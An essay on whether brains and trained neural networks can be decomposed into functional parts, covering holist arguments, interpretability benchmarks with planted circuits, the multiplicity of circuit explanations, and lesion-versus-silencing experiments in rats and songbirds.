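The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa made the holist case in his book *The Entangled Brain* (2022). In *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, on The Brains Blog, he supposes that several brain regions, each with its own function, together carry out a mental process. If the regions interact weakly, a researcher can work out the process from their separate functions. Pessoa calls the process emergent if those functions do not approximate it well.

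Pessoa's main example is fear extinction, in which an animal that expects a shock after a light learns that the light is now harmless. *Not Every Thing Must Go*, a commentary critical of Pessoa by Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard, describes the simple model he rejects. In that model, the thalamus supplies sensory information, the hippocampus supplies information about the surroundings, the amygdala triggers fear, and the medial prefrontal cortex suppresses it. Pessoa objects that many more regions take part and that many of them connect in both directions. The amygdala and the prefrontal cortex send signals to each other, so neither clearly comes first. He thinks neuroscientists could study each region separately without discovering that together they extinguish fear.

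Pessoa also argues that a brain region's function changes with circumstances. De Brigard (2024), in *Luiz Pessoa’s The Entangled Brain*, recounts Pessoa's discussion of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure traditionally associated with vision. The colliculus also responds to other senses and to the state of the body, and the same stimulus can lead an animal to approach in one setting and move away in another. Pessoa therefore describes each region by a "functional profile", the degree to which it takes part in various functions. In *The Entangled Brain* (2023), a short version of his book, he treats networks and circuits as the functional units.

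Holists differ on details, but their argument usually has this form:

1. Brain regions influence one another strongly, nonlinearly and in both directions.
2. What a region does therefore depends on what other regions are doing.
3. To decompose a system is to say what each part does independently of the others, and then to derive the behaviour of the whole.
4. So nobody can decompose the brain.
5. A mechanistic explanation requires a decomposition.
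6. So explanations of the brain must come from somewhere else, such as the dynamics or layout of whole networks.

The evidence for strong interaction is good, so most of the dispute is about the definition of decomposition in the third step. In *Getting over Atomism*, the philosopher Daniel Burnston finds that definition in a 2008 paper by Pessoa, where "each subsystem operates according to its own intrinsic principles, independently of the others". He finds the last two steps in the work of the philosophers Anthony Chemero, Michael Silberstein and Charles Rathkopf, who accept that decomposition works for some simpler systems.

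### A stronger claim

Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, goes further than Pessoa. He attacks the assumption that a capacity P of a system S is a list of capacities of its components,

P(S) = P₁(S₁) ∧ P₂(S₂) ∧ ... ∧ Pₘ(Sₘ),

where ∧ means "and". On this assumption each component keeps its capacity whatever surrounds it, and a researcher can take the system apart and put it back together. Schierwagen concludes that decompositional analysis does not apply to systems with strong nonlinear interactions, and that attempts to reverse-engineer the brain are bound to fail.

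His evidence comes from the cortical column, a small vertical block of tissue that many neuroscientists took to be the repeating unit of the cortex. Two large projects, Blue Brain and SyNAPSE, built their simulations on that idea. But the density and types of neurons vary, and nobody has found a standard microcircuit that computes one basic function. This is a serious problem for the idea that the cortex is built from repeating columns, but it counts against only that way of dividing the cortex.

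The general argument draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system simple if a computer could simulate every model of it, and complex otherwise. He held that complex systems cannot be built up from parts. Schierwagen equates Rosen's complex systems with strongly interacting ones. Trained neural networks are a counterexample, because they are densely connected and nonlinear, yet a computer executes every step. Strong nonlinear interaction is therefore not enough to make a system complex in Rosen's sense. The brain might still be complex for another reason, but Schierwagen mostly assumes that it is.

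Schierwagen also cites a theorem that weakens his argument. Andrey Kolmogorov proved that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. For example, when a and b are positive, a × b is the exponential of log a + log b. Nonlinearity therefore doesn't rule out a mathematical decomposition, but there may be many, and their pieces need not correspond to anything in the tissue. Schierwagen argues more convincingly that very different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the organisation from behaviour alone. But that is a reason to collect other evidence, such as wiring and the effects of interventions.

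### Replies to Pessoa

Boone and colleagues answer Pessoa with the example of a feedback loop that physiologists have decomposed. When the body cools, receptors signal the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, which lifts the inhibition on a pathway to the spinal cord. The muscles then shiver, and the heat they produce warms the body. The receptors signal the change, the inhibition returns, and the shivering stops. Every part of the loop influences every other, yet researchers worked out the mechanism by repeatedly dividing it into parts with well-defined functions.

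Thermoregulation, like Watt's governor, shows that a loop alone does not prevent decomposition, but it is a favourable case because body temperature changes far more slowly than neurons fire. Signals between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex return much faster, so there is less reason to expect those two regions to separate as easily. Boone and colleagues anticipate that Pessoa might set thermoregulation aside because it is automatic. They reply that automatic and cognitive processes are not sharply divided and that evolution probably reused old circuit designs, but neither point addresses the difference in speed.

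They also object that Pessoa confuses explanation with prediction. A mechanic may be unable to predict how changing one part will affect a car, but can still explain a breakdown in terms of the car's parts. This objection is fair when there is too much detail to make the prediction. But if a complete description of the parts and their connections still gave the wrong prediction, it would be hard to see how it explained anything. Someone who defends decomposition by no longer requiring it to predict the system's behavior needs another way to tell when a proposed division into parts is wrong.

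Boone and colleagues' best point is that small parts of a mechanism need not have functions that resemble the behaviour of the whole. They make it in reply to Pessoa, who asks how the function of the amygdala could add up to fear extinction. During extinction, for example, some neurons in the midbrain reduce inhibition in the amygdala, which is a definite function even though everyday psychology has no name for it. Boone and colleagues concede that neuroscientists may lack concepts linking such local functions to behaviour, and they leave open whether anyone will find those concepts. They are more sceptical of Pessoa's plan to replace categories such as memory and attention with evolved behaviours, because researchers could lose track of what they set out to explain.

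Other commentators disagreed about how much had to change. The neurologist John Krakauer titled his commentary *Modular Brain, Entangled Argument*. Wyble's *In Defense of Modular Thinking* (2023) argued for pluralism. *Tangling with the Entangled Brain* (2023) supported Pessoa's view and argued that neuroscientists call the brain a complex system but mostly don't design their experiments accordingly.

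In *Unraveling the entangled brain*, Druckmann and Rust largely accept Pessoa's diagnosis and ask what researchers should do next. They compare neuroscience to the early study of temperature, when scientists had to improve their thermometers and their theory of heat together. On this view, researchers can reasonably start with a crude division of the brain if they are willing to replace it. For instance, recordings from single areas revealed activity that persists while an animal holds something in memory, and this discovery didn't require a theory of the whole brain.

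Their example of a better division is a series of experiments on a region at the front of the mouse cortex that holds a planned movement in memory. Druckmann and his collaborators described its activity as several overlapping patterns, each spread over many neurons. When they disturbed the region, the patterns linked to memory recovered but others did not. The recovery depended on the matching region in the other hemisphere, which supports Pessoa's claim that the function extends beyond one region. But the researchers understood the result only because they had decomposed the activity, using patterns instead of places as the parts.

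Pessoa (2024) later took a more radical position in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, arguing that even basic network models are too limited for biological systems, whose connections change over time and whose levels of organisation affect one another. This is a better argument against fixed parts than feedback alone, because if the wiring changes during a task, a description of the parts at the start may be out of date by the end.

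### Functions that vary with context

Burnston thinks holists have refuted only one kind of decomposition, which he calls atomism. An atomist specifies each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, then explains the whole in terms of those functions. On this view, changing a part's surroundings may stop it from working but should not change its function. Burnston agrees with holists that brains don't meet this condition. His alternative, contextualism, requires only that researchers can say what a part does in a given context, and that different parts change their functions in different ways as the context changes.

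One of Burnston's cases is area MT, the standard example of a motion area. Its cells also respond to depth, and 94% of them are selective for both motion and depth. The two responses are statistically independent, and stimulating the area electrically can alter an animal's judgements of depth. Because the same cells respond to both features, splitting MT into a motion part and a depth part cannot save the view that each area has one function. On Burnston's account, MT represents motion in some contexts and depth in others, but still differs from areas that represent other combinations of features.

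Burnston then asks how one group of cells could change function. In an experiment by Ryan Canolty and colleagues, monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor through an electrode in the motor cortex. The same cells were active in both tasks, but their firing had one repeatable relationship to the tissue's background electrical rhythm during reaching and a different repeatable relationship during cursor control. Burnston thinks the rhythm helps determine the cells' function in each task.

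A study of human memory bears more directly on holism. People drove around a virtual town and then answered questions about either the distances between shops or the order in which they had visited them. The same three broad brain regions synchronised in both tasks, at 1–4 cycles per second for distance and 7–10 for order. The researchers also measured how many of the shortest paths through the network passed through each region. Rathkopf had argued that such whole-network measures are explanatory where decomposition fails. Here, the researchers used them to propose that one part, the medial temporal lobe, has a separate role in coordinating the slow rhythm across the network. Researchers can therefore use a network measure without accepting holism.

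Burnston acknowledges that most of this evidence is correlational. He cites two experiments in which disrupting synchrony between regions impaired memory in rats and value-based choices in people. These results make it more likely that the rhythms matter, but they don't show that the rhythms switch a region from one function to another. We also learn very little about the motor cortex by calling its function "moving the cursor" during a cursor task, since other regions help move the cursor too.

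A more general weakness of contextualism is that a researcher could save any division into parts by announcing a new context whenever a part did something unexpected. Burnston's safeguard is to look for changes in context that don't alter a part's function. For example, MT represents depth whether the stimulus moves or stays still, so a researcher can rely on that function in both conditions. The safeguard works only if the researcher says in advance which new conditions should leave the function unchanged, because otherwise the theory just lists past results.

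Burnston takes especially seriously the objection that a mechanism may keep expanding until it includes the whole brain and its history. If a region works as it does only because of an outside influence, a researcher can add that influence to the mechanism, but the influence may depend on something else, which she must then add too. Burnston accepts that some systems might be like this, and says that only research on each system can settle whether it is. He suggests that brains may avoid the problem with resets, brief periods in which one arrangement ends and the next can begin.

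### Where the argument holds

Holists and contextualists use "context sensitivity" both for a change in how a unit responds to one of its inputs and for a change in the function the unit computes. Suppose a unit receives a signal x from the senses and a signal c from elsewhere in the network, and its output is x × c. When c is 1 the unit passes x on, when c is 0 it blocks x, and when c is −1 it reverses x. A researcher who recorded only x and the output would list three functions for three contexts, but if she also recorded c, she would find that the unit computes the same function, multiplication, in all three.

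The unit follows the same rule in every context, although its output varies. If all the context sensitivity in a brain were like this, strong interaction wouldn't prevent us from describing the parts. Studying the parts in isolation would still fail, because the unit might do nothing with c disconnected. Pessoa's example of fear extinction supports this conclusion about method, but not the claim that the circuit has no parts with functions of their own, because explaining a circuit by its regions is different from studying those regions separately.

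The holist argument is much stronger if the rules keep changing, or if every boundary a researcher draws leaves out something that changes the rules inside it. The researcher would then have no stable description of a part to combine with the others. Whether brains are like this is an empirical question, and researchers cannot settle it by showing that brains are densely connected. For a trained language model whose weights stay fixed while it produces an answer, the rule for every neuron is known exactly, but it is still an open question whether people can find larger parts whose rules are simple enough to understand.

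Interaction does count directly against independent modulation. In the multiplying unit, changing c changes the effect of x, however well the researcher understands the rule. Burnston's defence of decomposition therefore gives little reason to think that researchers can remove one function and keep the rest. If the same MT cells represent motion and depth, silencing them is likely to impair both.

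### Can mechanisms be disrupted separately?

A related dispute in the philosophy of causation concerns what an intervention leaves unchanged. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward represents a causal system with one equation for each effect. He calls the equations modular if one can intervene on any effect, replacing its equation, without changing the other equations. The idea is that if two mechanisms are distinct, it must be possible in principle to disrupt one and leave the other working.

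Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems have to be modular, with each causal relation alterable without changing the others. Her counterexample in *Causation: One Word, Many Things* (2004) is a carburettor in which fuel reaches a chamber by two routes. The chamber's shape helps determine how much each route contributes, so reshaping it to alter one relation alters the other as well. Engineers design it this way because a separate physical mechanism for each causal relation would waste space and material.

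A defender of Woodward can reply that the intervention need not involve the shape, since an engineer might fix the flow along one route from outside. Cartwright would answer that nothing guarantees such an intervention exists. The defender could also say that two relations belong to one mechanism if nobody can disrupt them separately. But this makes separability true by definition, so it gives no assurance that the parts a researcher has already named are separable. Cartwright's example seems enough to show that researchers need evidence in each case that relations can be disrupted separately.

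Even where Woodward's condition holds, it does not guarantee that components can be modulated independently. For example, extra drive to the inhibitory cells of an inhibition-stabilised circuit leaves the equation for the excitatory cells intact but still lowers their activity.

These positions lead to different conclusions from the same experiment. Suppose a researcher silences MT and a monkey can no longer judge the direction of motion:

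- An atomist concludes that MT's function is to represent motion.
- Burnston would conclude that MT does this in tasks like the one tested, and would want to repeat the experiment with a depth task.
- Pessoa would conclude that the network needs MT for the task, which leaves open what MT itself contributes.
- On Woodward's account, the researcher can trace the loss to MT if the silencing left the other mechanisms intact.
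- Cartwright would ask her to show that it did, since a method that also damaged nerve fibres passing through the area could produce the same loss.

The last two concern whether the experiment isolated a cause, and the first three concern what function to assign once it has. A researcher needs to answer both questions before inferring a function from an ablation.

### Dividing up artificial networks

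In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this literature to trained networks. They object to the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. Interpretability researchers often look for parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. The experimenter's choices affect whether the method finds fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones. Many researchers regard this as a flaw because they expect a single correct list of features.

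Williams and colleagues reply that biologists explain the same organism at the level of organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes call for different and sometimes cross-cutting models. On this view, researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

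Pluralism is a sensible response to features of different sizes. One dictionary may contain a single feature for dogs and another a feature for each breed, and both may be accurate. But if someone claims that deleting the dog feature will stop a model from recognising dogs, and the model still recognises them, the claim is wrong whatever its purpose. A division that is useful for predicting behaviour may still be poor for removing it, and Cartwright's carburettor example is a reason to test removal separately.

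Williams and colleagues also borrow a distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the part of the network that represents something, such as a direction in its activations, and the content is what it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to find a direction that correlates with dogs and conclude too quickly that the network uses it to represent dogs.

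Research on "beliefs" in language models shows why this matters. Several groups trained simple classifiers that predicted from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one group described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such classifiers did not generalise well. They also argued that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and altered the activations to check whether the model's answers changed.

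A similar exchange improved research on introspection. Early studies measured only whether models described themselves accurately, which a model could do from general knowledge about systems like itself. After philosophers pointed this out, a collaboration between the two fields tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. These two cases are the most persuasive part of the argument that interpretability needs philosophy, because in both a conceptual distinction led to a different experiment. The advice on decomposition is less developed. Under pluralism, several divisions may be acceptable, but researchers still need experiments that can show when a particular division is wrong.

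## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

One way to find out whether a method divides systems incorrectly is to try it on a system that people already understand. The researcher ignores what she knows, analyses the system as she would a brain or a language model, and then compares her answer with the truth. The comparison may show that she found parts that don't exist or missed parts that do, mistakes she probably wouldn't notice when studying a brain.

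### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game console. They took the idea from a 2002 essay by Yuri Lazebnik, who asked whether biologists' methods would let them repair a radio. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches). The resulting simulation can run the original games and shows the state of every transistor at every moment.

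Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, executes it using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers, then repeats the cycle. Each unit occupies a known area of the silicon, and an engineer can describe how its outputs depend on its inputs. Decomposability and locality therefore hold for the chip, and a good method should find these units.

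Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each without player input. To lesion the chip, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped two games for 200. It stopped only one game for the other 186, about 5% of the chip's transistors.

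No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who got this result from an animal might conclude that some of its cells were. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, and one game may need a circuit before its first picture that the other two don't need. A different set of games would probably have produced a different list of transistors. Some lesions may also have stopped a game by causing interference, because a transistor that is stuck on can send false signals to circuits that never needed it.

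The other analyses gave results that look a lot like published findings about brains.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several "types" | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
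| Average the activity in each region | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Several links, but none from the accumulator (a register for results) to the other registers in Pitfall | Some of the links are real, but the accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little of how the chip computes |

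Jonas and Kording also compared the activity of 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together.

Several of these results are true, which makes the study more worrying, because someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told which results to believe. The analysis of links between regions detected real connections, missed another, and produced a false one between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

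Jonas and Kording attribute much of the difficulty to the choice of behaviour. Starting a game uses a large part of the processor, so researchers learn little about what a lesioned transistor does when the game fails to start. The same lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who expects to find adders can look for them.

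They raise several objections to their own comparison. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and a damaged brain can reorganise itself. They answer that most of these differences make the chip easier to study, since it has a single kind of component and no randomness, and the experimenter has complete access to it. Anyone who thinks the same methods work better on brains therefore has to explain why. This answer is less persuasive about redundancy and reorganisation, which change what a lesion does.

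Another objection is that a microprocessor and a trained network store their programs in different places. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders run on the same processor and differ in the program on the cartridge, so researchers who lesioned the chip were looking for a difference that lies mostly outside it. A trained network stores what it learns in its own weights, so it could contain a part devoted to one task. We can therefore learn little from the microprocessor about how often networks contain such parts, but it does show that damage can selectively abolish one behaviour in a system that has no part for that behaviour.

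### Networks with planted mechanisms

For a closer comparison, researchers build neural networks with mechanisms they chose in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what each component does. However, compiled networks are unusual in that most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition, so a method could succeed on them and fail on a network that learned from data.

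Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, deal with this by training new networks to copy the compiled ones. During training, they run the compiled program on one input and overwrite one of its variables with that variable's value on another input. They do the same to the matching component of the new network, and adjust the weights until both give the same output. A network could pass this test and still do part of the computation outside the planned circuit, which is the set of components and connections meant to perform the task. They therefore also overwrite components outside the circuit, and penalise the network if its output changes. The resulting networks have realistic weights and known circuits. The collection has 86 of them, most for small tasks such as removing repeated items from a list.

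Gupta and colleagues used 16 systems with known workings to compare five methods of finding circuits. They scored each method by how well it separated the circuit's real connections from the rest. ACDC intervenes on connections one at a time and discards those with little effect. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen edge attribution patching score about 91% of the time. A refined version of attribution patching, which averages gradients over several points, did about as well as ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep, although an earlier comparison had found the two about equal. That comparison relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong.

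A method that fails on these small networks might still be faithful on the largest language models, though Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst case and argue that it would not be. They noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. The simpler form of attribution patching may therefore have failed because of how they made the networks.

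The planted circuit is an imperfect reference because components outside it can still affect the output. In the network trained to copy its input, replacing any one outside component with its average activation changed at most 1% of the outputs, but replacing all of them at once reduced accuracy to 63%. Many outside components mattered when they were set to zero instead, and in one network, zeroing the typical outside component changed 75% of the outputs. Training had only stopped these components from carrying information about the input, so they could still supply a constant signal that the rest of the network relied on.

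Researchers studying ordinary language models don't know the true circuit, so they estimate a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the signals outside it and measuring how closely the output still matches the intact model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score. They took the planted circuit in each of ten InterpBench networks and made alternative circuits of the same size by swapping some of its parts for others. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answers as the intact network on new inputs.

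When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the faithfulness score ranked the worse of two rival circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. When the replacements were zeros, the range was 8.4% to 70.2%. On one network, the score using zeros was wrong in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and a rival. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better ones.

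Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals from outside a circuit can change how its parts behave, so a circuit may score highly because it works well with the artificial signals. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits, 96 of the rankings reversed. They had selected those pairs for this test, so the result shows that context can cause the error but not how often it does. Their own measure of which circuit is better also replaces outside signals, and it compares the circuits' answers rather than their mechanisms.

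Newer benchmarks combine planted networks with ordinary ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models, but only one of the models has a known circuit. For the other four, it ranks methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they find, and Geng and colleagues' results are a reason to treat those rankings with some caution. Mueller and colleagues also tested methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons, while a method trained on that variable did best.

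Most of these tests check whether a researcher can locate a mechanism, but a researcher can do so and still misunderstand what it does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) therefore labels each component of InterpBench networks with its role in the original program, to test explanations written by language models.

Planting a mechanism in a network is difficult. For *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), researchers tried to add 30 tasks to InterpBench. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight tasks. The networks that pass such checks may be those whose mechanisms are easy to plant, and perhaps easy to find.

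If a method fails on a planted network, researchers should stop treating its results as self-evidently correct. But no one can turn these failures into an error rate for large language models, because the planted networks are tiny, each performs a single task, and the people who made them chose mechanisms that divide neatly into parts. A large model's mechanisms may not divide this way, in which case a method that made no errors on the benchmark could still mislead researchers.

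### Many explanations that pass the same tests

All these benchmarks assume one right answer to recover. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that a computer could check an enormous number of possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. It might check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

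In the first of two searches, Méloux and colleagues started from the network and looked for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. They found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Either reading is allowed if it is consistent with the readings of the neurons that follow. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network.

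They started instead from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could serve as its intermediate steps. To pass, a group had to respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found passing groups for both, with a total of 159 different ways to match steps to groups.

Some of these explanations are nearly the same, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection that hardly matters. But many conflict, because they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

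As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so neither trend is enough to predict how many explanations it would have.

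Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that results on toy networks may not generalise, and they ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a model might not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more if she wants to remove a behaviour, because a second circuit may still produce it after the first is disabled.

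*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) later took the question to language models, proving that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same task. The proof is mainly a counting argument. A large model has so many possible circuits that some very different ones will add up to almost the same output. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, a small difference in output won't change it. The proof shows that such circuits exist but not that the model uses more than one of them.

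Experiments on whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms have given conflicting results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits looked specialised for word frequency, but connections found with one set of words mostly worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits could not replace one another. Both results could be right, because the copying study varied the words, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the analyst's choices, all of them defensible.

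In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested a common kind of demonstration, such as one by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz used a set of similar two-step questions in three smaller models and chose 12 neurons for each question. He copied activations into all 4,096 subsets of these neurons from a simpler question, whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba, in the riddle). Copying into all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying into random neurons never did.

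The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Yavuz looked for alternatives only among the 12 neurons he had selected, so the model may contain others. However, he identified the separate subsets from the model's scores for the two answers and did not check what the model would write.

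A group of neurons can pass the usual control and still have little to do with the content of a question. In a further experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But when he gave the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals, the preference hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, much like the constant signals in the InterpBench networks.

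Non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each changed the answer were more common when the model only weakly favored the right answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 successful cases with a weak preference and 4 of the 13 with a strong one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

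## Interventions and recordings in living nervous systems

Yavuz could copy activations from one run of a language model into another and repeat the experiment thousands of times. Neuroscientists have cruder methods, which include destroying part of a brain, silencing it temporarily, stimulating it, and recording from it without interfering. The results often seem to support conflicting conclusions about what the part does.

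### What a double dissociation shows

A patient may pass a colour test but fail a motion test just because the motion test is harder. If both tests draw on a single ability, moderate damage to that ability could impair performance on the harder test but not the easier one. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules this out, provided that both patients took the same tests and that scores on both tests rise with the ability. We can therefore conclude from a double dissociation that the two tasks do not depend on exactly the same resources. Henson's argument for a second measurement works the same way.

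To conclude that one damaged area handles motion and the other colour, a researcher must also assume that the damage is confined to the areas she names, that the two brains were organised alike beforehand, and that everything outside the damaged areas still works as it did before. The last assumption is the weakest in a densely connected system, because damage in one place can cause disturbances elsewhere. Neurologists call this diaschisis, and Parker (2022) argues in *Neurobiological reduction* that experimenters pay it too little attention.

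One of Parker's small circuits shows how such disturbances can hide one neuron's influence on another. Neuron X inhibits Y and Z, and Z also inhibits Y. Suppose removing X frees Y from two units of inhibition. Removing X also frees Z, and if Z then inhibits Y by two more units, Y's activity doesn't change. An experimenter who recorded only Y would wrongly conclude that X has no effect on it.

A disturbance can also make an area look responsible for work that happens elsewhere, and a double dissociation does not rule this out. Suppose that silencing one area of a bird's brain disrupts only a downstream area that produces song, while silencing a second disrupts only a downstream area that controls feeding. The results form a perfect double dissociation, even though the downstream areas, not the silenced ones, produce song and control feeding.

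### Silencing an area and destroying it

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found errors of this kind in rats and songbirds by comparing brief silencing of brain areas with permanent damage to the same areas. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat learned its own precise sequence of paw movements for the task. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, had already shown that rats keep such a skill after losing the motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced the motor cortex of five trained rats by injecting the drug muscimol, performance fell sharply. It also fell when they stimulated the area by optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

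The clearest comparison came from a single rat. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the senior researcher, Bence Ölveczky, accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, without any practice in between, the rat pressed the lever as well as it had before the drug. The injections reached far less tissue than the lesions destroyed, so the size of the affected area does not explain why silencing did more harm.

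Researchers could look more closely in zebra finches because the brain circuit for their song is well understood. A region called Nif excites another called HVC, which most researchers believe generates the song's timing. Finches that lost Nif on both sides began singing again two days later, and their songs were close to the originals. Finches with muscimol in Nif usually sang within 20 minutes, but their sounds were as variable and unstructured as those of young birds or of adults without HVC. Injections slightly above Nif and nearer to HVC had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

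Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC in freely moving birds, to find out what happens in the first two days after a lesion. In the four birds with successful lesions, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during song was back to normal by the third. HVC activity initially changed more in birds that lost more of Nif.

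A chain of neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose each neuron in HVC needs 10 units of input to fire, and gets 8 from the neuron before it and 4 from Nif, so the chain runs. Without Nif, each neuron gets only 8 and the chain stops. But neurons tend to become more excitable when their activity has been low for some time. If the threshold falls from 10 to 7, the chain runs again in its original order, because the connections between HVC neurons always determined that order. Otchy and colleagues simulated a more realistic chain and found that it recovered whether the neurons changed their thresholds, their electrical resistance or the strength of their inputs.

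The two methods give different results because they test different things. Silencing shows that HVC depends on Nif's input at that moment, while the lesion shows that the song's pattern is not stored in Nif. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* names this distinction in its title. An area has an instructive role if it supplies the content of a behaviour, and a permissive role if it only keeps other areas in a state where they can work. The constant signals from outside the planted circuits in InterpBench seem to have had a permissive role.

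Lesions don't always give the right answer. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover because the lost area was never directly involved, or because another area took over. *Methods matter* gives an example of another area taking over, from research on rapid eye movements. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can each trigger these movements, and they back each other up like the components in max(a, b). Permanent loss of one area causes only a temporary deficit, but loss of both causes a lasting one.

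Otchy and colleagues chose skills that the animals could not practise during recovery. This makes relearning unlikely but doesn't rule out a backup that already existed. The recordings from HVC make homeostatic recovery the better explanation for the finches. The case for homeostatic recovery is weaker in the rats, because nobody had identified the circuits that perform the lever task.

A behaviour can recover without the circuit returning to its old state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned to nearly its original form, but some neurons were still less active than normal when the birds were not singing.

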